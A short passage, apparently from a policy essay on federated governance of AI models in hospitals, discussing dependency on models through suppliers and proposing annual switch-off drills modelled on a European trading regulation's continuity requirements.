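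Stopping a model can affect a hospital even if the hospital's own agents don't use it. A supplier's agents may depend on the model, and the hospital might learn this only when deliveries stop. Under federated governance, the shared agreement could require members to disclose which models they rely on and what they would do without them.

The European trading regulation is a precedent for this planning. It requires a trading firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorder in the market, to have another way to manage its outstanding orders, and to test its continuity arrangements every year. The hospitals could run a similar test by switching off their main model for a few hours each year, with extra pharmacists on duty, and counting how many urgent orders arrive late.
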